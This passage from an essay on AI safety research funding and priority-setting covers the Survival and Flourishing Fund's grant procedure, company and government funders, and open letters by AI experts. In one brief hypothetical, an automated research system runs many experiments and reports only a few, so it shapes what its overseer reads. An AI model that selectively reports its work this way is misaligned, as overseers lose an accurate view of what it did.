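The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes much less money, but its unusual procedure is designed to avoid decisions by consensus. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in grants, recommended on the advice of 12 temporary evaluators called recommenders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis of the 89 organisations on the list, classifies 86% of the money as going to AI.

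The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, described the process from a recommender's side. Together with the fund's own account, his description gives these steps:

1. An organisation applies, and a group of trusted people, chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, can give it a small early grant. In 2024, at least $10,000 of this money guaranteed a place in the main round.
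2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
3. Tallinn does the same for the recommenders, which determines how much money each of them can direct.
4. Software gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, it assigns $1,000 of a recommender's money to the application where that recommender's curves show it would do the most good, taking into account what the application has already received.
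5. Tallinn can adjust the result, and he decides whether to make each grant.

To see how this differs from a committee vote, suppose the imaginary foundation sets aside $200,000 for three projects that each want $100,000. It appoints two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and lets each direct $100,000. Each rates, on a scale of 0 to 10, the value of giving another $1,000 to each project. For simplicity, the ratings stay the same until a project is fully funded.

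| Project | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory of AI goals | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Test for resistance to shutdown | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Audit of medical chatbots | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

A committee using the average scores would fund the audit and the shutdown test but not the theory project. When Ana and Ben take turns, Ana's first 100 payments of $1,000 go to the theory project, and all of Ben's money goes to the audit. This fully funds the theory project, which Ben considers worthless, and gives nothing to the shutdown test, which they both like.

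The curves can make this result less extreme. Suppose Ana thinks the theory group needs $60,000 for a mathematician and would use the rest less well, so her rating drops from 10 to 5 after the first $60,000. She rates the shutdown test 7, so she expects her next $1,000 to do more good there. She ends up giving $60,000 to the theory project and $40,000 to the test.

The outcome also depends on how the foundation divides the money between its recommenders. If it let Ben direct the full $200,000, he would fund the audit and then the shutdown test. The theory project would get nothing, as under the committee. So under this procedure, an unpopular project gets money only if somebody the donor trusts wants to fund it.

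The 2025 results contain similar cases. Recommenders in the "freedom" track, whom the fund had asked to consider how AI could strengthen or threaten liberty, directed $1,561,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, while those in the main track directed only $46,000 to it. A laboratory at Cornell University that studies responsible AI received $170,000, all of it from the "fairness" track, where recommenders consider how AI could help people with little power. The fund's artificial recommender, which uses the average of everyone's curves, gave neither organisation anything, though this may be partly because other recommenders had already funded them.

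Tallinn's influence is visible in the totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected its freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million each, but it attributed $13.99 million to recommenders in the freedom track and $1.8 million to those in the fairness track. Each track had three recommenders, so the difference came from how much money they could direct. Fairness projects did better than these figures suggest, because recommenders in every track could support any application. Projects that had asked to be considered under fairness, or under both freedom and fairness, received $14.31 million.

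The main argument for the procedure is that requiring consensus can eliminate unusual ideas. Mowshowitz thought that recommenders still took too few risks, especially on abstract mathematics that would probably fail but could matter enormously if it succeeded. The fund also discloses some disagreements, noting for example that at least two recommenders publicly opposed the $667,000 grant it recommended for a company called Ovelle Bio. But three of the 12 recommenders remained anonymous, so readers cannot always tell whose judgement they are relying on.

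Recommenders complain most about the lack of time. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to consider, and about $1 million depended on his decisions. He read most applications once. Even for the most promising, he seldom had more than an hour on the phone, and he felt most confident when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for the project. He acknowledged that this favoured insiders but didn't know how to prevent it under the existing structure. An outsider with a good idea may miss out on funding because none of the recommenders knows anyone who can vouch for her.

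*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critique by a recommender in the 2026 round, reports that the work took much longer than the 30 hours the fund had estimated. The critic thinks he read no application in full. He also found that some recommenders' curves did not match their opinions. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them when the critic objected. Because the procedure turns people's judgements into grants automatically, a badly drawn curve can allocate money in a way nobody intended.

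The head of the organisation behind the fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 applications, and that they divided up the work. He also pointed out that early grants deliver money faster, including over $8 million in April and May 2026. Even the critic thought the fund did more good than harm, and he credited its design with keeping decisions close to the donor's views. That benefits Tallinn but gives the people affected by AI no control.

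For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, some of it through separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and technologies that enhance human abilities. It said these rounds should reach projects that earlier ones might not have supported. The fund can therefore broaden its agenda quickly, but Tallinn and the organisers decide which subjects to add.

Both funds also assume that very powerful AI could arrive soon. For this reason, Mowshowitz spent more aggressively in 2024 than in 2021 and gave less weight to programmes that train new researchers. Coefficient Giving cited a similar forecast as its reason for moving faster. If both are wrong about the timing, having two funders with different procedures will not correct the mistake.

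### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, did not fund AI safety in 2025. Its programme on making society resilient to AI, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists no general application process or open call for the foundation, so a researcher has no standard way to propose a topic outside these areas.

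A third large funder reduces the field's dependence on Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn, and someone who helped build OpenAI will know a lot about its systems. But the foundation's wealth rises with OpenAI's value. If a researcher asked it to fund a study of whether OpenAI's main product harms teenagers, the trustees might approve the study and accept the results, but they would still have a conflict of interest. A rejected applicant could not know whether that conflict influenced the decision.

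### How companies control research

AI companies can direct research without giving grants, because they employ the researchers and own the computers and models. A company can put 50 people on a topic by reassigning them. It can also decide whether outsiders may examine a model's inner workings or only send it questions, and whether its own staff may publish what they find.

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted a broader category, notable models, and found that industry produced nearly 90% of them in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. Universities still produced more of the most highly cited research, so academics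 can still influence which ideas people discuss, but they have less opportunity to test those ideas on the most advanced systems.

The companies also affect what independent research costs. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger budgets so they can buy more computing power and pay enough to compete for the best people. It also wants employees of leading AI companies to leave and start safety organisations, and in 2026 it launched a programme to find and fund founders. People who make this move bring knowledge of the newest systems to safety research, but they may also bring the companies' views about which problems to take seriously.

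Company control of research can be useful because employees often see a new model months before anyone else, can test it in ways the company would not allow outsiders to, and can sometimes fix a problem as soon as they find it. An outside researcher might spend a year getting funding and access, and by then the model could be obsolete.

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how fragile this arrangement can be. In July 2023, the company created the team to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that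 OpenAI had never provided the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team could expect 20, which would be only 2% of the company's total if it later grew to 1,000. Outsiders could not check how much the team received. Managers could also use the same processors to build products, so every hour given to the team was an hour lost to commercial work. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI had made a public commitment, but no forum could require it to explain its conduct. Leike could resign and criticise the company, and the public could object, but neither could make OpenAI hand over the computing power.

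### Who picks the targets when AI systems do the research?

Control of computing power will matter even more if AI systems can do research themselves. Many employees of leading AI companies expect the full automation of AI research and development within a year or two, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Their forecast could be wrong, but OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had already reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which performs well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

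This can be true even if the AI system makes many of the choices. Suppose a manager asks a system to make a chatbot less deceptive. The system has to decide which kinds of deception to measure, which experiments to run first and which results to report. If it runs 1,000 experiments overnight and presents five, the manager has set the priority, but the system has chosen almost everything she will read about. She could review a sample of the discarded experiments, but that would take up some of the time she was using the system to save.

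Automation could also change which topics look attractive. An AI system can try thousands of solutions to a problem if a computer can score each attempt. It can't do this as easily when judging an attempt requires interviewing patients for a year, or when people disagree about what counts as success. A company that judges its research by the number of problems solved might therefore put more of its computing power into problems that can be scored automatically, without deciding that other problems matter less.

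*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* holds that human deliberation should settle research priorities. If a few managers chose topics for a large number of AI systems doing research, people would still be choosing, but everyone else would have no more say than before. The managers' choices would also affect much more research, and they would need fewer employees who could object to a topic, refuse to work on it or resign in public, as Leike did.

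### Government institutes and public grants

Governments can pay for research that neither donors nor companies want. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the bodies that governments had set up by late 2024 to study AI safety. Britain had budgeted £100 million until 2030, and the United States $10 million for 2024–25. At recent exchange rates, Britain's budget was smaller than Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

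The British, American and Japanese institutes tested advanced AI systems, did research, helped to develop standards and worked with other countries, but had no power to regulate companies. Their founding purpose limited the topics they covered, because they grew out of a British summit on the most capable AI systems, where cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of human control were particular concerns. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that this specialisation could lead the institutes to neglect fairness and bias. The usual defence is that a specialised body can keep up with fast-moving technology while existing agencies deal with AI in hospitals, schools and workplaces, but this works only if those agencies have enough staff and money.

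The institutes also depend on companies for some of what they study. Early access to a company's model lets an institute find dangers before the public can use it. Critics worried that such close relationships could affect the institutes' impartiality. An institute without legal powers has little to bargain with if a company withdraws access, so its staff have a reason to choose tests the company will accept.

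Britain later began to fund outside researchers on a larger scale. In July 2025 its institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among the partners. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, and Amazon offered computing power. The institute published an agenda of problems it wanted studied, and the project's advisory board of outside experts includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, that total funding had reached £27 million, and that the first grants would support 60 projects in eight countries.

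The Alignment Project gives academics money and computing power that they might otherwise find only by joining a company. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute's work, which gives the public indirect control that it lacks over a private foundation. But the project isn't a fully independent source of ideas, because several of its partners build or sell the systems under study, and Schmidt Sciences already funds AI safety directly. A researcher who disagrees with the agenda has to look for other funding, often from some of the same organisations.

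Public funders usually rely on panels of experts to compare proposals, and some of them share Tallinn's concern about consensus. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences, is piloting ways to find unconventional proposals that traditional review panels might not advance. It also plans to test whether changes to proposals, review methods, grant length and funding speed lead to better and more ambitious science. The pilot covers science in general, so its results may not apply directly to AI safety, but they could show whether a faster decision, or one made without consensus, tends to produce worse research.

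## Whom does an open letter by experts speak for?

Researchers who cannot direct money, staff or computing power can still appeal in public to the people who can. Since 2023, experts and AI company employees have signed several open letters that made international news. Most contain policy demands rather than research questions, but they can still change what gets studied because they show funders and officials which dangers experts take seriously. How much weight the letters deserve depends on what a signature is evidence of and whether the signatories have any right to speak for others.

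### What the letters asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its open letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), states that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The more than 1,100 early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, according to Fortune (2023).

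Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor whose work underlies modern AI. The sentence contains no specific request. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, it was meant to make such concerns easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them.

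In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety. They were a varied group that included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

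In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. They worried that AI systems might start to design their own successors faster than people could understand or control. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Its request comes close to a research agenda, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check that a rival company or country has slowed down.

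### Signatories select themselves

People who agree with an open letter sign it, and the organisers decide whom to approach first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), institute staff wrote the letter after consulting a few AI experts and the heads of several nonprofits, and everyone else first heard of it when asked to sign. The list of signatories does not show how many people declined.

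The 2026 letter is easier to assess because its signatories all belong to a group that outsiders can roughly count. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces figures that Andrew Trask compiled on the day the letter appeared, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
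| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The Google figure may be too high, because the signatories include people from Google Cloud while the staff number seems to cover only DeepMind. Mowshowitz points out that a much larger share of the best-known people signed. Still, about 96% of employees had not signed by that evening, and the table doesn't show how many of them disagreed, feared trouble at work, or had not yet seen the letter.

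An open letter can collect more signatures at a company where fewer people agree with it. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 800 might agree with the letter, but if the organisers know few of them and only 5% sign, the list has 40 names. At another company of the same size, only 100 might agree, but if they are close colleagues of the organisers and 60% sign, the list has 60 names.

The best reply is that some letters are meant to reveal a shared worry rather than to measure opinion. A researcher may worry about extinction but assume that her colleagues would laugh at her. If they have the same worry and make the same assumption, each of them will take the others' silence for disagreement. A letter signed by Hinton and Hassabis can end that silence even if the signatories are a small minority, which is what the Center for AI Safety meant by "common knowledge".

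The reply fails once somebody cites the number of signatures as evidence of what the field thinks. Four days before the pacing letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, launched a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the two camps as having competing theories of danger. Huang feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while the pacing coalition feared that powerful capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. OpenAI backed both letters. A funder can't learn from either list of signatures which fear is more common among researchers.

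### Some signatories stand to gain

The pause proposed in the letter would have applied only to work on systems more powerful than OpenAI's best model. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023), Spinellis objected that this would give other companies time to catch up, including many where signatories worked. Musk, who signed the letter, had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and he launched a competitor, xAI, that July. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation was also the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

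When asked about foreign competitors, the institute argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Over 1,500 professors also signed the letter within days, and most of them presumably had no company to protect.

The extinction statement drew the opposite suspicion, because the heads of the leading companies had signed it. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. A company that warns its product could end humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false, and academics such as Hinton signed the statement too. But the statement gives no argument that a reader could check, so its value as evidence depends entirely on the signatories' judgement and honesty. Their interests therefore matter more than they would in a research paper.

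In 2026 the companies were even more involved in the drafting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that OpenAI helped shape the petition's language. A later Axios article attributed this help to OpenAI researchers. The difference matters because researchers can act on their consciences, whereas a company that drafts its own employees' petition is lobbying. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief listed the early complaints, which were regulatory capture (companies shaping rules to suit themselves), virtue signalling, naivety about China, and an industry asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

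The signatories answer the last complaint by saying that a company that slowed down alone would lose out to its competitors. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, which the table illustrates with invented payoffs. In each cell, the first number is how well company A does and the second is how well company B does.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

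If company B slows down, company A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both slowed down. A government that could check and enforce a joint slowdown would make that better outcome possible. An employee can therefore sincerely want a slowdown while her company keeps racing.

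This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture. A company that wanted to protect its lead would also ask for rules that bind everyone, since a general slowdown could leave newcomers permanently behind. To tell the two motives apart, outsiders would need to know who would set the pace, who would check it and whether the limits would fall hardest on leaders or on challengers, none of which the letter specifies.

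Signing is also harder for employees at some companies than at others. Anthropic staff who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto on the same day, arguing that spreading powerful AI widely was the safeguard against a few companies controlling the future. A copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 names from Anthropic and only 62 from Meta, but each Meta signature is probably better evidence of independent conviction.

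### People sign the same text for different reasons

A few weeks after the pause letter, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred people on the list with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories from their own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. From 143 emails they received 37 contributions and held 21 interviews. They did the study for a university course, and it was not peer-reviewed.

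Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

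These signatories all thought that companies were developing AI too fast. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. A few shared the letter's focus on threats to humanity's survival, but many worried more about disinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, scams with cloned voices, military use or job losses. A funder who took their signatures as support for research on extinction would have been wrong about most of them.

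Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample is tiny and biased. It contains only signatories who chose to reply, and they replied after the letter had drawn heavy criticism, so some may have played down how much they had agreed with it. The study therefore can't establish what share of the 2023 signatories had doubts. But a few clear cases are enough to prove that a person can sign a letter while rejecting its main request.

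Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, defended signing a letter without agreeing with all of it. Nobody agrees with everything in such a document, he said, so "You weigh it up", and on balance the letter matched what he believed. The institute also said that it did not expect full consensus. Voters weigh up party manifestos in the same way, and no large group could act together otherwise. This is a sound reason to sign, but it means that readers can take a signature as support for only the weakest claim that could have persuaded someone to sign. For the pause letter, that claim was that AI was moving too fast.

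The organisers of the 2026 letter let signatories add comments, and 70 of the 1,134 people listed in akrolsmir's copy did. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao thought human survival depended on one, and another colleague, Micah Carroll, wanted the option of an indefinite ban. Without the comments, the three would seem to hold the same opinion.

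Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the text was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signatories. If he is right, organisers can gain signatures by making a text vaguer, so a letter with more signatures may commit its signatories to less.

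### Names can be false

The published list of signatories to the pause letter briefly included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Neither had signed, PC Gamer reported, citing *Vice*. The institute said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before its planned release and that people had then maliciously added others' names. It tightened its process and said that every name at the top of the list was now genuine, but it did not say the same of the names further down.

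The Future of Life Institute now says it confirms every name it publishes by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review each one. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* reports that staff confirmed names by email or through personal contact. These checks make another fake signature in Xi Jinping's name unlikely. They are weaker for an unknown signatory, since a reply to an email shows only that somebody controls the address, and a free address does not prove that its owner is a professor.

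Signature totals deserve more caution than the names at the top of the list. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the pause letter gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, but the institute's website now lists 31,810. Checks may have removed the rest, though neither source explains the difference. In 2025 people could also sign the superintelligence statement through the campaign platform Eko. In the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) suspected that this route had lighter checks but counted towards the same total.

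Almost a quarter of the signatories in akrolsmir's copy of the 2026 letter were anonymous (267 of 1,134). Employees who fear for their jobs have a good reason to hide their names, and organisers can know who signed without publishing their names. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym. Readers can count an anonymous signature but learn little from it, because they don't know who took the position and can't ask that person about it.

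### The press may report a different letter

The 2015 letter on research priorities, which grew out of the Puerto Rico conference, prompted an early complaint of this kind, though it was directed at journalists. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), CNET and BBC News presented an optimistic document as a plea to protect humanity from machines, without quoting anyone who had helped write it. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, said it was meant to calm such fears and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software invading applicants' privacy. He said runaway superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us".

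Then Musk announced his $10 million gift and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. *Popular Science* added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was. The reporters had exaggerated what the letter said, but they were partly right about the people behind it.

Something similar happened in 2026, when CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* was more accurate, noting that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. CNN's headline would still have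 fairly described Gao's opinion.

If a letter is vague enough for both Ball and Gao to sign, a reporter can choose between their readings, though organisers can fairly say that they don't write the headlines. Signatories whose position the press gets wrong can do little beyond writing their own correction or removing their names.

### Nobody has to answer for what follows

The organisers of an open letter face no forum, in Bovens's sense, that can question and judge them. The six months after the pause letter passed without a pause, and nobody could require the institute to explain why it had asked for something its own signatories did not expect. If the companies had complied and this had delayed a useful medical system, no signatory would have had to answer to the patients. The writer Josh Bernoff noticed a related weakness in the pause letter's wording. The letter addresses its main request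 to AI laboratories, but elsewhere it describes things that ought to happen without indicating who should do them, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible if they are not done.

The usual defence is that a letter is only advice, and officials who act on it remain answerable in the normal way. Many signatories want that. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. In 2026, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should determine the pace of AI.

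This defence works well for Winfield, who has no power to carry out what he recommends. It works less well for Amodei, who could assign Anthropic's staff and computers to the tools that the pacing letter requests. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to such work. Journalists and the companies' own employees can now compare these published commitments with what the companies later do. This accountability is mild, because the only likely penalty is embarrassment.

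### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers

The pause letter also drew authority from people who had not signed it by citing their research, which it could do without their consent. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023) that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that served the institute's supporters.

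The four researchers published a joint reply through DAIR (2023), a research institute Gebru founded. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as ways to identify AI-generated media, but thought hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted attention on exploited workers, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their systems produce.

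They also challenged the signatories' standing. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, and added that academics who largely depend on Silicon Valley's money should not either. They argued that the people most affected should have a say, such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

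The institute replied that it also cared about discrimination and other present harms, had supported laws against them, and wanted everyone with a stake to contribute. This answers the charge of indifference, although people still dispute whether attention to extreme risks crowds out attention to present harms. It does not answer the charge about the institute's standing to speak for others. The institute says that AI experts and the heads of AI-focused nonprofits advised on the text, and it does not list gig workers among the advisers. Gig workers had not appointed the four critics either, but the critics were asking for those workers to be heard, which requires less authority than speaking for them.

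### Why such campaigns have had influence

Governments and companies respond to open letters even if the letters are poor evidence of what experts think. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) studied campaigns between 2013 and 2019 on autonomous weapons, ethics and safety, and employers' conduct. He explained their successes with two theories.

One treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Earlier research suggests that such networks persuade governments under five conditions:

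- The issue is prominent and uncertain.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- Good data exist, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts act early, or while officials still treat the choices as technical.
- The experts are more credible and united than their opponents.

Belfield judged that AI researchers largely met these conditions. The 2015 letter on research priorities, for example, came early enough to influence how governments later framed their national AI strategies.

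The other theory is about bargaining. Companies found AI specialists hard to replace, so an unhappy group of them could do real harm to a company. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Also in April, 50 researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a centre linked to an arms company. KAIST soon made clear it would not work on autonomous weapons. In such cases a list of names is partly a threat, because it shows an organisation how many people might refuse to cooperate.

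Belfield chose his cases to illustrate the theories and did not compare them systematically with campaigns that failed, so his account is plausible but untested. He also worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he belongs to the community he describes. Success in one place did not carry over to another. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, yet in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute.

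Belfield was unsure whether researchers would keep this influence. He thought it might be shrinking as the debate became more political, though it was unlikely to disappear. Universities were also training more specialists, which could weaken researchers' bargaining power unless demand grew as fast. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from criticising their employers even after leaving. Automation may now weaken their position further. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code, Axios reported. If companies need fewer engineers, the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may have had more leverage than their successors will.

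Belfield's account explains why officials and managers listen to AI researchers, but leaves open whether they should. Neither of his lists includes anything about representing people, and a well-organised industry lobby could also have access, unity and skills that are hard to replace.

### What a reader can conclude from a letter

An open letter with verified signatures proves that certain people publicly endorsed a certain text. After July 2026, nobody could truthfully claim that only outsiders wanted a way to slow AI down, because the chief scientists of two leading companies had signed a letter asking for one. One well-placed signatory is enough to refute such a claim, so how the organisers found the others does not matter for this purpose.

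Finding out how common a view is requires surveying people who did not volunteer their opinions. A comment under plex's post about the superintelligence statement quotes a poll in which 64% of respondents thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. If the pollsters sampled well, those percentages are better evidence of public opinion than the statement's 50,000 signatures, and would be even if a million people had signed.

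People who sign an open letter authorise its organisers to speak only for them, and only in the words they signed. The letter does not oblige anyone else to follow it. Suppose every AI safety researcher in the world signed a letter urging a foundation to fund its AI control programme. The trustees would learn what those researchers wanted and might find their arguments persuasive, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty algorithm would not have agreed to anything. Anyone who thinks she should accept the researchers' choice anyway has to give a reason that does not depend on the number of names. The most common reason is that the researchers know more than she does.

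## Does expertise entitle researchers to choose the priorities?

AI researchers know more about AI than the rejected job applicant, and she may be happy to admit it. Getting from there to the conclusion that they should choose what gets studied takes an argument with three premises:

1. Some research questions are more worth studying than others.
2. Researchers can tell which ones better than anyone else can.
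3. Whoever can tell best should choose.

Nearly everyone agrees that some research questions are more worth studying than others. People disagree about whether researchers are the best judges of which ones, and whether being the best judges would give them the right to choose.

### The case for scientific freedom

Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) is the best-known defence of letting scientists choose research priorities. Polanyi imagines helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, few of those pieces will fit together. If each gets a full duplicate set, the group will do little better than its best member. They do far better working side by side on one puzzle, where everyone can see each new piece go in and look for the next one it makes possible. A supervisor who told every helper what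 to do would limit the group to what one person can notice.

Polanyi thought science worked in the same way, with published results in place of the visible puzzle. Each scientist is best placed to spot the next step in her own area, and she chooses her problems in response to what others have just found. No central authority could know as much as all of them together, so science advances fastest when they choose their own problems. He compared this to a market, in which prices let buyers and sellers adjust to one another without a planner.

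Scientists also discipline one another by judging whether work is plausible, valuable to science and original. Nobody can judge all of science, but a chemist can judge some physics and a physicist some astronomy, and these overlaps spread a common standard. Polanyi wanted funders, public or private, to back the people and subjects that scientists collectively considered most promising. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but he accepted that risk to keep out cranks.

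Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American research during the Second World War, reached a similar view from inside government. In *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), he told the president that broad scientific progress comes from "the free play of free intellects". He expected progress on cancer and heart disease to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps ones the discoverer did not expect. Since nobody could pick those subjects in advance, he argued that the government should support a wide range of basic research and let universities decide its method and scope.

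But Bush gave scientists less power than Polanyi did. He wanted the agency that distributed the money to answer to the president and Congress, because he thought science could not otherwise keep its proper place in a democracy. He also named areas, such as housing, agriculture and public health, that private money would neglect and the government should support. Under his plan, scientists decide how to study a subject, but the accountable agency makes the final decision on where public money goes. In 1968 Congress used this power to explicitly add social science, which Bush had left out, to the mandate of the National Science Foundation, the agency that grew out of his report.

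### From scientific progress to public benefit

Even if Polanyi's argument holds, its conclusion is about the advancement of science. A foundation that wants AI to be good for people would also have to assume that the research that scientists value most also helps people most. Polanyi did not make that assumption. He thought practical benefits were incidental and impossible to foresee, and he called the aim of guiding science towards public welfare "nonsensical".

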